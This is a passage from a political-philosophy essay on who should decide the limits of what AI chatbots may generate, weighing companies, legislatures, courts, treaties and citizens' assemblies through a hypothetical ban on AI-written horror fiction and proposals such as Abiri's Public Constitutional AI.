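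Fallon's solution does not end the regress, because someone has to decide whether courts should have a veto at all, and a vote on that would need its own rules about who may vote. Believers in unlimited majority rule face the same regress, since they cannot use a majority vote to justify majority rule. Berlin's two questions still remain separate. A court might draw the private area more narrowly than a legislature would, so a person who knows who drew the line still has to ask where it is.

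### Candidates for drawing the line

Companies now set most of the limits. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that better procedures cannot give them the authority to do so. For example, Meta's Oversight Board gives reasons for its decisions, but this cannot justify Meta having any power over people's posts. Abiri recommends three principles for regulation. Institutions that the public already accepts should make the important rules, people should be able to recognise the rules and the reasons for them, and anyone affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial review of it.

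Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holder uses it rightfully. That belief matters because people resist rules they consider arbitrary. But even if the public considered a ban on horror stories rightful, horror readers would be no freer. The right to a second look most helps an individual who disagrees with everyone else.

Unelected officials might also set the limit. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that people usually have good reason to accept the decisions of public health officials and car designers. These decision-makers answer at least indirectly to democratic institutions, and can give reasons that others may contest. Schuster and Kilov think AI research should focus less on involving people in training and more on making AI accountable to the people it affects.

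Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, gives the public a much larger role. A country would write an AI constitution and require, or strongly encourage, all developers of the most capable models to train them on it. A campaign would first educate people about AI, and then hearings, assemblies and online consultations would collect their ideas. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would draft the text, partly in private so that they could bargain, and the public or an elected body would ratify it. An "AI Court" would hear complaints that a model had violated the constitution, and developers would use its rulings as precedents when training new models. The state could enforce the scheme with fines, or by protecting compliant companies from some lawsuits.

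This would answer the complaint about who decides far better than any company survey has. It would also make the question of how much is decided more urgent, since a user could no longer escape a bad norm by switching chatbots. Abiri gives more detail on how people would write the constitution than on what it might leave to each user. A user who won in the AI Court might also have to wait for the next model to see any change, because Abiri thinks it impractical to keep retraining models already in use.

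Abiri leaves open whether the plan complies with the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. On one interpretation, the amendment protects private speakers from the state, and forcing a company to train on official principles resembles forcing pupils to salute the flag, which the Supreme Court forbade in 1943. On another, the amendment protects the quality of public debate, which a democratic constitution for AI might improve. The first interpretation could protect horror readers indirectly, by stopping the state from forcing a company to refuse them, but it could also stop the state from forcing a company to write for them.

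Other philosophers begin with fairness instead of institutions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims, in which AI is aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. They think it is not enough for an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards give too little guidance when an AI deals with several parties and leave out the need to justify its behaviour to everyone it affects.

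Gabriel considered three ways of finding fair principles, according to Google DeepMind (2020). One is the "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone behind the veil would not know whether they liked horror. If they did, a ban would take away something they valued, and if they didn't, other people's stories would hardly affect them, so they would have good reason to leave the choice to each adult. They would also have good reason to ban sexual deepfakes, since they might turn out to be the person depicted. This offers democrats and liberals some common ground, because a fair procedure itself produces a limit on what the public may decide. But nobody actually chooses from behind the veil, so someone has to work out what people would choose, and those who think machine-written fiction harms society may reach a different answer.

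Gabriel also considered human rights as a possible basis for consensus, since they have wide international support and a basis in several philosophical traditions. Treaties that no single government can rewrite already protect some of these rights, but they leave a good deal of room for restrictions. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive "information and ideas of all kinds" but allows restrictions necessary to protect public morals. A government that disapproved of horror or erotica could try to use that exception. The covenant also binds states, so a user would normally need a national law to enforce it against a company.

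| Who draws the line | Main advantage | Main danger for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Knows the product and can act quickly | Can withdraw any freedom it grants |
| Legislature | Every citizen has a share in electing it | A majority may restrict tastes it dislikes, for every provider at once |
| Court | Can hear one person's complaint, however unpopular | Judges may be wrong, and voters cannot easily overrule them |
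| Treaty | No single government can rewrite it | Broad exceptions and weak enforcement against companies |
| Citizens' assembly | Members hear evidence before they decide | Most users had no part in it, and the organisers frame the questions |

None of these bodies looks safe on its own, and whoever sets the norms has an obvious interest in keeping the limit on them loose, so it would make sense to separate the two jobs. An assembly could recommend a short list of protected choices, the legislature could enact it, and courts could hear complaints from individual users. Companies would still decide what to sell, but neither a regulator nor a public consultation could require all of them to refuse a protected request. Users would still be subject to each company's arbitrary decisions, which is tolerable while they can easily leave. If one assistant became unavoidable, the legislature would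 have to protect those choices against the company as well.

### A ban after a fair hearing

Suppose a country with no such list consults its citizens properly. An assembly spends months on AI and fiction and hears from horror readers. Parliament then follows the assembly's advice and bans chatbots from writing frightening stories for anyone, with a review after two years.

Liberals have to concede that this law has a much better claim to obedience than a norm drawn from a company survey, since every adult had a share in electing the parliament. They must also concede that the freedom the law removed was never secure while it depended on a company's goodwill. To protect private reading, they need a political body that will do it and enough public support for the protection to last.

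Defenders of democracy have to concede that a fair procedure can produce a bad law, and that the adult can no longer get the story despite having had a vote. They also have to accept some limits on what a majority may do, because a parliament that silenced the horror readers before the review would destroy the fairness its authority depends on.

The two sides would still disagree about whether the adult is less free. Berlin would say yes, even if the law were a good one. Republicans might say no if the readers had a real chance to contest the law and it took their interests into account. They would also disagree about whether a taste with no political importance deserves protection from a majority, and about what should happen while people argue. A follower of Waldron would tell the readers to campaign for repeal, while a follower of Dworkin would let a court strike the law down if its supporters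 had acted out of contempt for the readers' tastes.

If the law is unjust and the readers have to campaign against it, they go without the stories for at least two years. If a court strikes down a justified law, the public bears any harm the stories do. That harm is probably small for fiction that one adult reads alone, so the court's mistake would be the less harmful one. A ban on tools for making deepfakes would have to be weighed differently, because the court's mistake could hurt people who have never used a chatbot.
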